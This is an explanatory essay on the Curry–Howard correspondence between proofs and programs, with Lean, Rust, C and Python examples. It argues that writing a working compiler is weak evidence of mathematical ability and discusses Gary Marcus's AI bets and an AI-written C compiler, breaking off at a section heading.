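# The Curry–Howard correspondence and AI: compilers and formal proofs as tests of mathematical ability

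## How a proof can be a program

The Curry–Howard correspondence is an exact match between logic and programming. Each proposition, a statement that is true or false, matches a type, the label a programming language uses for the kind of value a piece of code takes or returns. Each proof of the proposition matches a program of that type, and each step in simplifying the proof matches a step in running the program. The correspondence is named after the logicians Haskell Curry, who noticed the first part of the match in 1934, and William Howard, who set out the rest in 1969. Proof assistants, the software in which people write proofs as code for a computer to check, put the idea to daily use. Two of the best known, Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025), are based directly on it.

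AI systems now write large programs and large computer-checked proofs. Some people argue that if a proof is a program, an AI that can write a hard program has already shown mathematical ability. How well this argument holds depends on the details of the correspondence between proofs and programs, which a two-line program can introduce.

### Swapping a pair

Programmers write a type after a colon, so `7 : Nat` means that 7 is a natural number. If A and B are types, then `A × B` is the type of pairs whose first element is an A and second is a B, and `A → B` is the type of functions that take an A and return a B. The following Lean function takes a pair and returns it with the elements swapped.

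```lean
def swapPair (A B : Type) (h : A × B) : B × A :=
  (h.2, h.1)
```

Here `h` is the input pair, and `h.1` and `h.2` are its first and second parts. The code works for any types A and B, such as names and salaries. If A and B are propositions instead, ∧ ("and") replaces the × in the pair type.

```lean
theorem swapAnd (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

If `h` is a proof of "A and B", its left half is a proof of A and its right half is a proof of B. Pairing the right half with the left half, in that order, gives a proof of "B and A". This proof is the one a logic textbook would give, and it is also the function that swaps the two halves of a pair.

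Lean checks the theorem by working out the type of the code after `:=` and comparing it with the type declared before it. The check doesn't depend on whether A and B are true. The one assumption is `h : A ∧ B`. The rule for `.right` takes anything of type X ∧ Y to something of type Y, so `h.right` has type B, and by the matching rule `h.left` has type A. The angle brackets build an X ∧ Y out of an X and a Y. The declared result is B ∧ A, so the first slot needs a B and the second an A, which `⟨h.right, h.left⟩` supplies. If the code were `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, Lean would report a type mismatch because the first slot would contain an A instead of a B.

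*Propositions as Types* (Wadler, 2015) works through the same example in the two systems where the match between proofs and programs first became exact. One is natural deduction, a set of rules for proofs that Gerhard Gentzen published in 1935. The other is the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that Alonzo Church devised for an unrelated purpose. Removing the program text from Church's rules and replacing × with "and" and → with "implies" gives Gentzen's rules.

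### The matches one by one

Each way of building a proposition has a way of building a type beside it.

| Proposition | Type | What a proof consists of |
|---|---|---|
| A implies B | function, A → B | a function from proofs of A to proofs of B |
| A and B | pair, A × B | a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | tagged choice, A + B | a proof of one side, with a tag for which side it is |
| falsity | empty type | nothing; the type has no values |
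| not A | function from A to the empty type | a function from proofs of A to proofs of falsity |
| for all x, P(x) | dependent function | a function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x) |
| there exists x with P(x) | dependent pair | a particular x (the witness) and a proof of P(x) |

The main case is implication, which corresponds to a function. Quanta Magazine's *The Deep Link Equating Math Proofs and Computer Programs* uses the proposition "if it's raining, then the ground is wet", which becomes a function from evidence of rain to evidence of wet ground. Having the function does not establish that it is raining. Applying it to a proof that it is raining produces a proof that the ground is wet, which is the rule of modus ponens.

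The tag in the "or" row makes proof by cases the same thing as a program that branches. To get from "A or B" to "B or A", a program inspects the tag, and in either case returns what it found with the opposite tag:

```lean
example (A B : Prop) (h : A ∨ B) : B ∨ A :=
  h.elim (fun a => Or.inr a) (fun b => Or.inl b)
```

`fun a => …` is Lean's notation for a function of `a`; `Or.inl` and `Or.inr` attach the tags "left" and "right".

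Falsity corresponds to the empty type, which has no values. Nobody can call a function that takes a value of this type, so the function may have any return type. This is the logical principle that anything follows from a contradiction. Negation needs no rules of its own, because "not A" means "A implies falsity". We can prove that "A implies B" and "not B" together give "not A" by chaining two functions. The first turns a proof of A into a proof of B, and the second turns that into a proof of falsity.

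The two quantifiers, "for every" and "there exists", need types that an ordinary programming language lacks. A normal function returns the same type of value for every input, while the return type of a *dependent* function varies with the input. For example, a dependent function can return a proof of P(4) for input 4 and a proof of P(5) for input 5. These are different propositions and hence different types. The theorem that for every natural number there is a larger one uses both quantifiers.

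```lean
theorem exists_larger : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n < m :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The proof is a function of `n` that returns a pair. The first half is the witness, `n + 1`. Substituting it for `m` in `n < m` gives the type of the second half, `n < n + 1`. Lean's library has a proof of this for every number, `Nat.lt_add_one`, and applying it to `n` gives the second half. Applying the whole theorem to 4 gives a term that simplifies to the pair of 5 and a proof that 4 < 5.

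Simplifying is the third level of the correspondence, the one that Howard added. Take the swap and feed it a pair made on the spot from `a`, a proof of A, and `b`, a proof of B:

```
(fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩) ⟨a, b⟩
⟨ ⟨a, b⟩.right , ⟨a, b⟩.left ⟩
⟨b, a⟩
```

A programmer would read these three lines as a function call followed by two look-ups. A logician would read the first line as a roundabout proof, which joins proofs of A and of B into a proof of "A and B", then applies the swapping theorem to get "B and A". The last line proves the same thing without the detour. Gentzen showed that one can remove every such detour, leaving a proof that mentions only the premises, the conclusion and their parts. Consistency follows because a detour-free proof of falsity would have to be built from the parts of falsity, and falsity has none.

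All this requires programs to finish. A function that only calls itself could have any return type, including falsity, so allowing such functions would make every proposition provable. Church's typed calculus prevents this because every program in it halts, but some computable functions cannot be written in it. Lean translates each recursive function that a proof relies on into a form that must terminate. Most everyday languages allow endless loops, which is one reason why extending Curry–Howard to ordinary software needs a separate argument.

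### From Curry to Lean

Accounts differ on how much of the correspondence Curry saw in 1934. Wadler credits him with observing that every function type can be read as an implication, and that such a type is provable exactly when some function has it. In Klev's account, the 1934 paper only hinted at this, and Curry and Robert Feys demonstrated it in a 1958 book. Howard's *The formulae-as-types notion of construction* (1969) extended the correspondence to "and", "or" and "for all", carried it into arithmetic, and proposed one reading of "there exists" as a pair consisting of a witness and a proof that the witness has the required property. These notes circulated privately until 1980, when they were printed in a volume for Curry's eightieth birthday. Howard wanted an account of what constructive mathematicians mean by a construction, and judged this one "certainly too crude" for that.

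The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz had a very similar mapping from proofs to terms in 1968, as Piccolomini d'Aragona points out in *Prawitz's 1968/1970 homomorphism* (2026). In the Netherlands, Nicolaas de Bruijn arrived at the idea independently and used it to build Automath, a language for writing mathematics together with a program that checked it. He began the project in 1967. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, calls Automath the first proof assistant of this kind. Howard's work directly inspired Per Martin-Löf, who developed dependent types into a full foundation for constructive mathematics during the 1970s. In the 1980s, Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet introduced the Calculus of Constructions, from which Coq grew.

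Lean's core language descends from the same calculus. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and it has since become the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, and later led the formalization of the proof.

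### What the kernel checks

A theorem in Lean is a definition. Avigad, de Moura and colleagues explain in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the system's textbook, that the keyword `theorem` is a version of `def` and that the checker treats the two alike. The statement of the theorem, which comes before `:=`, is a type. A *term* is any expression that has a type, and proving the statement means writing a term of that type after `:=`.

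People write Lean in a convenient notation that omits many details. According to Lean's reference manual, the system fills in these details as it translates the notation into a much simpler core language. It then passes the result to the kernel, a small program that [only checks terms](#) against the rules of the type theory.

Because the kernel is separate from the translation step, an error in the translator cannot by itself turn a non-proof into a theorem. Independent kernels are a further safeguard, since a fault in one is unlikely to recur in another. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete second checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. It can recheck the whole of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original kernel. Kernels do contain errors, which a later section discusses.

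What the kernel certifies is that this term has this type. Whether the type expresses what its author had in mind is a separate question, and Lean's guide to validating proofs keeps the two apart. Suppose that someone formalizing "there is always a larger number" types ≤ in place of <:

```lean
theorem oops : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n ≤ m :=
  fun n => ⟨n, Nat.le_refl n⟩
```

The kernel accepts this. The witness is `n` itself, and the proof is that every number is at most itself, so the theorem does not establish that a larger number exists. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof but still has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

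Many of those definitions come from Mathlib, the community's human-reviewed library of mathematics in Lean, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. According to Hales, it has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. A proof that uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib, much as `exists_larger` cited `Nat.lt_add_one`.

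Few people write long proofs as bare terms. They use tactics, commands that build the term piece by piece while Lean displays what remains to prove. The swap looks like this with tactics:

```lean
theorem swapAnd' (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

`constructor` splits the goal B ∧ A into two goals, B and then A, and each `exact` line supplies a term for one of them. A lecture in the VIASM (2026) course on Lean in Hanoi compares a term proof and a tactic proof of this theorem and notes that the underlying term is the same. A tactic can search, guess, or call an outside program. Bugs in a tactic don't affect soundness, because the kernel checks the term it produces. Tactics go back to Robin Milner. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* recounts that he wrote an early prover at Stanford and made it interactive after concluding that fully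 automatic proof was not practical.

### Gaps and axioms

Lean accepts `sorry` as a proof of any statement, with a warning, so people use it to sketch a long argument before filling in the steps. If a theorem relies on an earlier lemma that contains `sorry`, the editor still marks the theorem as successful even though part of the proof is missing. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. A `sorry` appears in that list as `sorryAx`.

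An axiom, in these terms, is a constant with a type and no body. Declaring one of type P amounts to declaring P true. Nothing prevents a user from declaring an axiom of type `False` and deducing that 2 = 5, so a theorem that uses home-made axioms is worth only as much as they are. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones:

- `propext` (propositional extensionality): two propositions that imply each other are equal.
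- `Quot.sound`: when one groups the members of a type by some relation, for instance numbers by their remainder on division by 7, related members count as equal in the result.
- `Classical.choice`: from a proof that a type has at least one member, one obtains a member.

Together these yield the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false. In the table's terms, a proof of "A or not A" carries a tag for which side holds, so a program that supplied one for every A would decide every mathematical question. The early correspondence left the law out for that reason and covered intuitionistic logic, used by mathematicians who accept only proofs that construct what they assert. Timothy Griffin found a computational reading of classical logic two decades after Howard's notes, in a programming operator that lets code jump back to an earlier point.

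### Proofs that check but do not run

Choice goes further than the excluded middle because it produces data. In Lean its type is `Nonempty α → α`, where `Nonempty α` is the proposition that the type α has a member. No rule determines which member it returns. Lean doesn't let a program extract a member from the proof that one exists, even when the proof gives one explicitly, as the proof of `exists_larger` does with `n + 1`. The reason is *proof irrelevance*, the rule that Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. The pair of 5 and a proof that 4 < 5 proves that some number exceeds 4, and so does the pair of 6 and a proof that 4 < 6. If a program could extract the number from such a proof, it would return 5 and 6 for equal inputs, so 5 would equal 6.

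Choice gets around the ban by returning a number without any means of computing it:

```lean
noncomputable def someLarger (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  Classical.choose (exists_larger n)
```

`Classical.choose` is choice for statements of the form "there exists". The kernel accepts the function because `exists_larger n` proves that a suitable number exists, `choose` turns that proof into a number, and the declared type is `Nat`. A companion theorem, `Classical.choose_spec`, proves that the chosen number exceeds `n`. But the function can't be run on 4 to produce a numeral, and Lean requires the label `noncomputable`. Choice doesn't compute an answer even when only one is possible. In an exchange in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a user applied choice to the set whose only member is 0 and asked Lean to simplify the result, but Lean returned the expression unsimplified. Buzzard's *The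 axiom of choice* gives an example closer to working mathematics. The fundamental theorem of algebra guarantees that the polynomial X⁵ + X + 37 has a complex root, and choice then gives a root to reason about but doesn't compute any of its digits.

An author who wants the number must keep it outside the proposition:

```lean
def larger (n : Nat) : { m : Nat // n < m } :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩

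#eval (larger 4).val   -- 5
```

The type in braces is again a pair of a number and a proof, but here the number counts as data, and Lean can run the function. Axioms in the proof do not prevent this. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual defines a function that returns the first odd number at or above its input, together with a proof that the answer is correct. The proof uses all three standard axioms, including choice, and the function still returns 5 for both 4 and 5, because Lean's compiler generates no code for proofs.

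In Howard's system, by contrast, if "there exists" is read in the weaker of two ways, simplifying a complete proof that some number has a property always ends in a particular number and a proof that this number has it. Mathlib lacks this guarantee because it allows the reasoning most mathematicians use. A theorem in Lean is therefore a program in the sense that it is a term with a type. The program that actually runs is the kernel, which takes the theorem's proof as input.

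### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking a term is mechanical, with one rule for each piece of the expression, as with the swap. Lean's checker can run forever on contrived input, but according to its reference manual, no case is known outside code written to provoke it. Finding a term for a given type is harder. Church and Alan Turing showed independently in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. A computer can list all possible terms, shortest first, and check each one. This procedure eventually finds a proof if there is one and never stops if there isn't, but for any theorem of interest it would have to check too many terms to be practical. Howard recalled decades later that a program for checking existing proofs, like de Bruijn's, did not seem very interesting at the time, whereas one for finding proofs of new results would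 have.

Finding a term can mean discovering a new argument or writing out a known one in enough detail for a kernel to check. The second job, called formalization, took so much work that for decades most mathematicians avoided it. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code, even though the people writing it started from a paper proof. Formalization done by an AI is called autoformalization, which Hales says became practical in 2026. The kernel applies the same rules whether a term is copied from a textbook or settles an open problem.

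## The argument that writing software tests mathematical ability

Since checking a term is routine and finding one can be hard, a difficult program looks like good evidence about whoever wrote it. Take a compiler, a program that translates source code, such as C, into instructions a processor can run. For an AI that has written one, the argument goes like this:

1. By the Curry–Howard correspondence, every program is a proof.
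2. A compiler is a long and difficult program.
3. So a compiler is a long and difficult proof.
4. Finding a difficult proof takes mathematical ability.
5. So an AI that writes a working compiler has shown mathematical ability.

People tend to assert these steps separately. Quanta Magazine states step 1 when it says that writing a program "becomes an act of proving a theorem". *Understanding Curry-Howard through Rocq* (2024), from the University of Washington's programming-languages group (UW PLSE), describes the code of an example mobile app as "a proof that the design and specification can be met". For step 2, the AI software company Modular treats a compiler as a benchmark for AI, though it also describes AI coding as "automation of implementation", which it thinks makes design more important.

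A reader's comment in an online discussion of OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) comes closest to making the whole argument. OpenAI had built a neural network that wrote Lean proofs for high-school competition problems. The commenter reasoned that, by the correspondence, the distance between solving mathematical problems and writing AI programs is zero, but conceded that programming an AI might be a different kind of problem from olympiad problems. This concession weakens the argument considerably, because two tasks can both consist of writing terms and still require different abilities.

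Carina Hong, chief executive of Axiom Math, a startup building AI for mathematics, told the venture firm Madrona that mathematics and code, "in a sort of Curry-Howard way, are actually twins". Hong also told Thought Economics, "We see math as code and code as math". Hong could make both remarks without accepting step 5. According to Latent Space (2026), a publication on AI engineering, Hong considers coding ability necessary but not sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and flexibility of a person.

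### Two objectors

Tim Daly has worked since the 1980s on a computer algebra system also called Axiom, which is unrelated to the startup. In a mailing-list message to the startup, Daly (2026) described trying to merge that system with Lean by turning mathematical definitions into types. A type `Continuous`, for instance, would contain the definition of a continuous function. Daly gave up because textbooks of counterexamples undermined the candidate types, and the types that suited one branch of mathematics did not match those that suited another. Daly concluded that "Types for LEAN and Types for programming are different Type towers", and that understanding continuity differs from writing code that captures it robustly.

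Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, criticizes the slogan behind step 1 in *Propositions as types: explained (and debunked)* (2023). He points out that all the main proof assistants keep propositions and types apart. Automath at first had two words, TYPE and PROP, for the same thing, but its users soon needed to distinguish them. One reason was that they had to write log 3 as log(3, p), where p is a proof that 3 is greater than 0, and nothing guaranteed that the answer stayed the same when p changed. De Bruijn solved this with the rule of proof irrelevance, which treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. The rule is unsuitable for ordinary data because it would make all numbers equal.

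Lean represents propositions as types, but it puts them in a separate universe, `Prop`, and rejects the keyword `theorem` for a program whose type is outside `Prop`. The function that swaps a name and a salary is therefore a definition in Lean, while the one that swaps the halves of "A and B" is a theorem. This separation matters less to the argument about compilers than what the types contain.

### What a compiler's type expresses

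A compiler takes text. It returns machine code, which is a sequence of bytes, or an error message if the source contains a mistake. In Lean the type is `String → Except String ByteArray`, where `Except` is a tagged choice between an error and a result. Here is a function of that type:

```lean
def refuseAll : String → Except String ByteArray :=
  fun source => .error source
```

It returns whatever text it receives, tagged as an error, and never compiles anything. Lean accepts it. The proposition with the same shape is "A implies A or B", and the same move proves it:

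```lean
example (A B : Prop) : A → A ∨ B :=
  fun a => Or.inl a
```

So a compiler of a hundred thousand lines, read as a proof, proves something that a logic student can prove in one line. A function that always reports success and outputs zero bytes would prove it too. Step 3 of the argument fails here because it infers the difficulty of the proposition from the difficulty of writing the program, and a proposition is only as hard as its easiest proof. UW PLSE's remark about the mobile app is true in a weak sense, because the code proves that some program has the app's type. Unless the type includes the design, this does not prove that an app can meet the design.

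The complete program has an even weaker type. A Rust program starts at a function called `main`, which usually takes no input and returns `()`, a type with exactly one value. This type corresponds to the proposition "true". The compiler reads source code and writes machine code through files that are not part of `main`'s type, and the empty program `fn main() {}` has the same type.

Any proof of a proposition is enough for a logician who only wants to know whether it holds. `refuseAll` proves the same proposition as a working compiler, but a programmer who replaced the compiler with it could not compile anything.

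Introductory examples hide the difference between proving a proposition and writing a useful program because their types are so restrictive. Suppose that every program finishes and that code cannot inspect the types it works on. A function that turns a pair `A × B` into a pair `B × A`, for every possible A and B, can then only swap the two values it receives, because it cannot make up a value of either type. Writing this program is the same job as proving the corresponding proposition. But the type `String → Except String ByteArray`, which a compiler might have, allows infinitely many functions, almost all of them useless as compilers.

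Types in ordinary languages still prove some properties of a program. *Bug-free Code* describes a continuum from languages without type checks to languages in which the programmer supplies a detailed proof of correctness, with Haskell in between. Rust's checker rules out many memory errors, such as reading data after the program has discarded it, as long as the programmer avoids the language's `unsafe` features. But a program can pass these checks and still fail to do its job. Regehr (2026), a computer scientist who works on compiler testing, cites a trial of a compiler written by the AI model Claude. The compiler's own code had passed its type checks, but the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 randomly generated programs.

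### A function that proves everything

Step 1 has a gap of its own, which concerns programs that never finish. In Rust one can write this:

```rust
enum Never {}

fn anything<T>() -> T {
    anything()
}

fn falsity() -> Never {
    anything()
}
```

`Never` is a type with no values, so it corresponds to falsity. The `<T>` means that the caller of `anything` can pick any type T. To check the function's body, Rust confirms that the call `anything()` returns a T. It looks up the declaration of `anything`, which allows any return type, so the types match. Rust warns that the function cannot return without calling itself, but compiles it anyway. `falsity` compiles for the same reason, with `Never` in place of T.

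The check is circular because it relies on the declared type of `anything` while checking its body, which in logical terms means assuming P in order to prove P. Unrestricted recursion in effect adds a rule to the logic that allows A to be inferred from "A implies A". The function that returns its input unchanged proves "A implies A" for every A, so every proposition follows. A logic that proves everything is unsound, so a proof in it is no evidence that the proposition is true.

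Calling `anything` never produces a value. The program runs out of memory for nested calls and crashes, or loops for ever. C has no way to write "for any type T", but the same body works under any return type that the programmer declares:

```c
int *f(void) { return f(); }
```

Rust has a similar hole, `todo!()`, which programmers leave where code is still missing. The compiler accepts it in place of a value of any type, much as Lean accepts `sorry` as a proof of any statement. Rust has no counterpart to Lean's `#print axioms` for finding it.

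A thread that LesleyLai started on the essay *Against Curry-Howard Mysticism* includes a Haskell version of the looping function. Another participant dismissed such objections as having no practical relevance. That is reasonable for everyday programming, because people rarely write `anything` by accident, and once a function has returned a value, the value exists. But the argument about AI only works if a program that passes the type checker counts as a valid proof. In Rust or C it doesn't, because the type checker doesn't check whether the program finishes.

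Lean rejects the corresponding trick, `theorem bad : False := bad`, because it cannot show that the recursion ends. Programmers can still write functions that never finish in Lean by marking them `partial`, but only if the return type can be shown to have a value, and the kernel then uses only the function's type, not its definition. Haskell for All's *The Curry-Howard correspondence between programs and proofs* (2017) avoids the problem by explaining the correspondence in Dhall, a small language in which every program finishes.

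Rewriting a compiler in such a language would make it a genuine proof, but only of "A implies A or B", which `refuseAll` also proves, since it finishes at once.

### Putting the specification into the type

One can keep the identity of programs and proofs by writing a more demanding type. Dependent types can express a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do. In the sketch below, `runs m b` stands for "the machine code m can behave in way b", and `allows s b` for "the definition of C permits the source program s to behave in way b".

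```lean
variable (Source Machine Behaviour : Type)
variable (runs : Machine → Behaviour → Prop)
variable (allows : Source → Behaviour → Prop)

def Correct : Type :=
  (s : Source) →
    Except String { m : Machine // ∀ b, runs m b → allows s b }
```

A function of this type takes a source program and returns either an error or machine code with a proof that the code does only what the source program permits. Writing one that compiles real C requires proving a serious theorem.

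Yet a function that always returns an error still fits. It never produces wrong code, because it never produces code. To exclude it, the specification has to pick out the source programs that a compiler must handle and withdraw the option of an error for them:

```lean
variable (valid : Source → Prop)

def CorrectAndComplete : Type :=
  (s : Source) → valid s →
    { m : Machine // ∀ b, runs m b → allows s b }
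```

A compiler could still satisfy this type trivially if the definition of `runs` gave some piece of machine code no behaviour at all. It could output that code every time, and the condition "every behaviour is permitted" would hold because there would be no behaviour to test. The type also doesn't cover speed. A compiler that packed the source text together with a C interpreter, a program that executes source code directly, would satisfy it as well as one that produced fast code, provided someone proved the interpreter correct.

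So the repair works, but it moves much of the difficulty into the definitions. Somebody has to write down what C means and what the processor does, and the kernel can't detect a mistake there. Such mistakes are easy to make. On the day OpenAI announced its olympiad results, Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, reported that one of the formal statements put a condition on a function f that should have been on another function, g. Stanislas Polu agreed that the statement was inaccurate. A definition of C runs to many pages, so it has more room for such errors than a school problem.

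Programmers often settle for a partial guarantee. Suppose a module defines a type `BalancedTree`, and the only way to obtain a value of that type is to call the module's function `balance`. The essay discussed in LesleyLai's thread argues that the type should not be read as the proposition that the tree is balanced, because the guarantee comes from the module's restriction on how values are created. The guarantee also depends on `balance` being correct, which the type does not establish.

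The original argument has a larger problem, because the Curry–Howard correspondence does not supply a proof of correctness for a compiler that merely passes its tests. Such a compiler written in Rust has no type stating that it is correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* argues that AI-written software should come with proofs that a computer can check, and people have built verified compilers, which come with such proofs. An AI that produced a verified compiler from scratch would have proved a hard theorem in the full sense.

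### The proof behind a correct program

Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the mathematical study of programming, connected programs with proofs in a different way. In 1969 Hoare published rules for using what is true before a piece of code runs to deduce what is true afterward. Dijkstra held that programmers should develop a program and its proof together. One can argue from their work that a correct program has a proof of correctness, and that a person who deliberately writes such a program must in some way understand why it works. The following Python function finds the largest entry in a non-empty list.

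```python
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    i = 1
    while i < len(a):
        if a[i] > m:
            m = a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m
```

The proof relies on a statement, called a loop invariant, that m is the largest of the first i entries. It holds at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first entry. Each pass through the loop looks at one more entry, replaces m if the new entry is bigger, and adds 1 to i, so the statement still holds. When the loop stops, i equals the length of the list, so m is the largest entry in the list. This is a proof by induction. A programmer who has never heard of induction still has to know what m should be at each step. Otherwise, they would have no reason to start i at 1 and m at the first entry.

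A compiler contains thousands of loops and recursive functions with conditions like this one, many of which depend on each other. Nobody gets nearly all of them right by luck, so this is a much better argument than the one from types. It does not use Curry–Howard, because the proof here is about the program rather than being the program itself.

The word "must" is too strong, because a program can be correct without anyone understanding why. For example, a program could search through all positive whole numbers x, y, z and all exponents n above 2, and stop if it finds xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Its specification is that it never stops. A competent student could have written this program in an afternoon in 1970, and it would have been correct, but nobody could have proved that until Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995. Compilers are much less extreme cases, but the example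 shows that having a correct program is different from having a proof that it is correct.

A programmer can also copy a loop from a textbook, or change a line until the tests pass. An AI has seen far more textbooks and can run the tests thousands of times. It is unclear how much understanding this requires. And if a program passes its tests but is wrong on other inputs, as Claude's compiler was on those 14 random programs, no proof of its correctness exists, so its author can't have understood one.

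The kind of mathematics the programmer has grasped also matters. The invariant for `largest` is obvious once someone states it. Most invariants in a compiler are probably like this, with the difficulty coming from their number and interactions. Research mathematics has plenty of such bookkeeping, but proving a hard theorem usually also requires a new idea.

### Shared skills

The remaining option is to drop the identity and claim only that writing a compiler and proving a theorem draw on the same skills. This is an empirical claim that logic can't settle, like the claim that good chess players make good mathematicians. A compiler would then be evidence of mathematical ability to the extent that skill at writing compilers and skill at mathematics are correlated.

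There are reasons to expect some overlap between programming and mathematical ability. In *Reification, Curry-Howard Correspondence, and Didactical Consequences*, Reinhard Oldenburg of the University of Augsburg proposes that the correspondence can unify competing theories of how people think mathematically. This hypothesis is about how to describe mathematical thinking, and it doesn't predict how well a particular programmer will prove theorems. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an article from the formal verification company Galois, more concretely lists what proving things in a proof assistant takes: "the ability to juggle abstractions as in pen-and-paper mathematics", a willingness to wrestle with complicated constraints in exotic languages, and a tolerance for pedantry that most people lack.

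Programmers would recognize all of those demands, but they come from getting a proof accepted by a kernel, and a mathematician can have a new idea without the patience for that work. The overlap between programming and mathematical ability is therefore likely to be larger for formalization than for discovering new arguments. Daly's objection also suggests this, since it concerns the gap between understanding a concept and writing code that captures it.

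The overlap between coding and mathematical ability is hard to measure in AI systems because newer models tend to be better at everything. If coding and mathematics scores rise together from one generation to the next, the cause could be a common skill, more computing power, or more training on both subjects. A cleaner experiment would train a copy of a model further on code alone and compare its mathematics with the original's. Without such an experiment, the natural check is to give AI systems research questions and have mathematicians grade the answers.

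### Marcus's list and the bet with Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, included both long programs and formal proofs in a test for AGI, without appealing to Curry–Howard. In May 2022, a day after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Three were to follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel, and work as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The fourth was to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or from conversations with a non-expert. "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count", Marcus added. The fifth was to take "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature written in natural language" and turn them into a form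 that a computer can verify.

Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. A clarification added in June 2024 requires a single system to do all three. After the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) restated the list in *Fortune*. Other backers brought the pool to $500,000. A week after the challenge, Musk had not replied.

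Marcus ordered the tasks from those that most people find easy to those that need great expertise, and put the proofs last, after the software. Listing the two separately suggests that he saw some difference between them. The fifth task also requires only formalization, so an AI could pass it without finding a proof of its own.

Both tasks reappear in a bet that did go ahead. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks agreed by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The list drops the earlier cooking task, since the two wanted to exclude robotics, and adds others, including writing legal briefs without invented cases, Pulitzer-calibre books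 and Nobel-calibre discoveries. The software task keeps its 2022 wording. A panel of judges decides the outcome, and each task should require no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the mathematical task, he and Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who first framed it, worked out an easier, narrower version, which appears in a footnote. The AI must formalize all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs must rely only on theorems and definitions that formal libraries already contain, or that someone can trace back to those libraries within a fixed number of extra pages, which the footnote does not specify. An early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83 per cent, while the forecast on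 a related Metaculus question put the chance of AI being able to formalize arbitrary proofs before 2030 at 90 per cent.

The judges would also have to mark the two tasks differently. For the 20 papers, a kernel can check every proof, and the judges need only compare the formal statements with the printed ones. The terms specify no such check for 10,000 lines of code, so the judges will have to decide what would convince them that a program has no bugs.

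## A C compiler written by sixteen Claude agents

Judging a long program became a practical problem in February 2026, when Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a C compiler of 100,000 lines that AI agents had written. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, so it can work on a long task by itself. As a proof, the compiler establishes no more than `refuseAll` does, but several people have run it, read it and measured it.

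### From C source to machine code

A C compiler works in stages. Take a function that multiplies its input by 2 + 6:

```c
int scale(int w) { return w * (2 + 6); }
```

The compiler parses the text, which means turning it into a tree. This tree records that the function returns a product and that one factor of the product is a sum. After checking the types, the compiler rewrites the tree as a list of small steps, called an intermediate representation:

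```
t1 = 2 + 6
t2 = w * t1
return t2
```

The optimizer works on this list. It replaces `t1` with 8, and it replaces multiplication by 8 with a cheaper operation, shifting the binary digits three places to the left. The last stage chooses instructions for a particular processor and decides which values to keep in registers, the few storage slots inside the processor itself. On a 64-bit PC the result could be:

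```
movl %edi, %eax
sall $3, %eax
ret
```

The function receives `w` in the register `%edi` and returns its answer in `%eax`. An assembler then encodes the instructions as bytes, and a linker joins the pieces of a large program into one file.

Each rewrite in the optimizer is valid only under some condition. For example, a shift by three places can replace multiplication by 8 but not by 9. If a compiler gets such a condition wrong, the translated program runs without an error message and gives a wrong answer. Chris Lattner (2026), who built Clang, one of the two leading free C compilers, argues in *The Claude C Compiler* that this makes compilers a demanding test, because compilers, unlike most applications, can't tolerate bugs.

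C has many obscure corners too. Regehr quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks writing a program that only reads C and makes sense of it, and was still fixing bugs a year later. Professional teams also make mistakes. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

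### The agents and their tests

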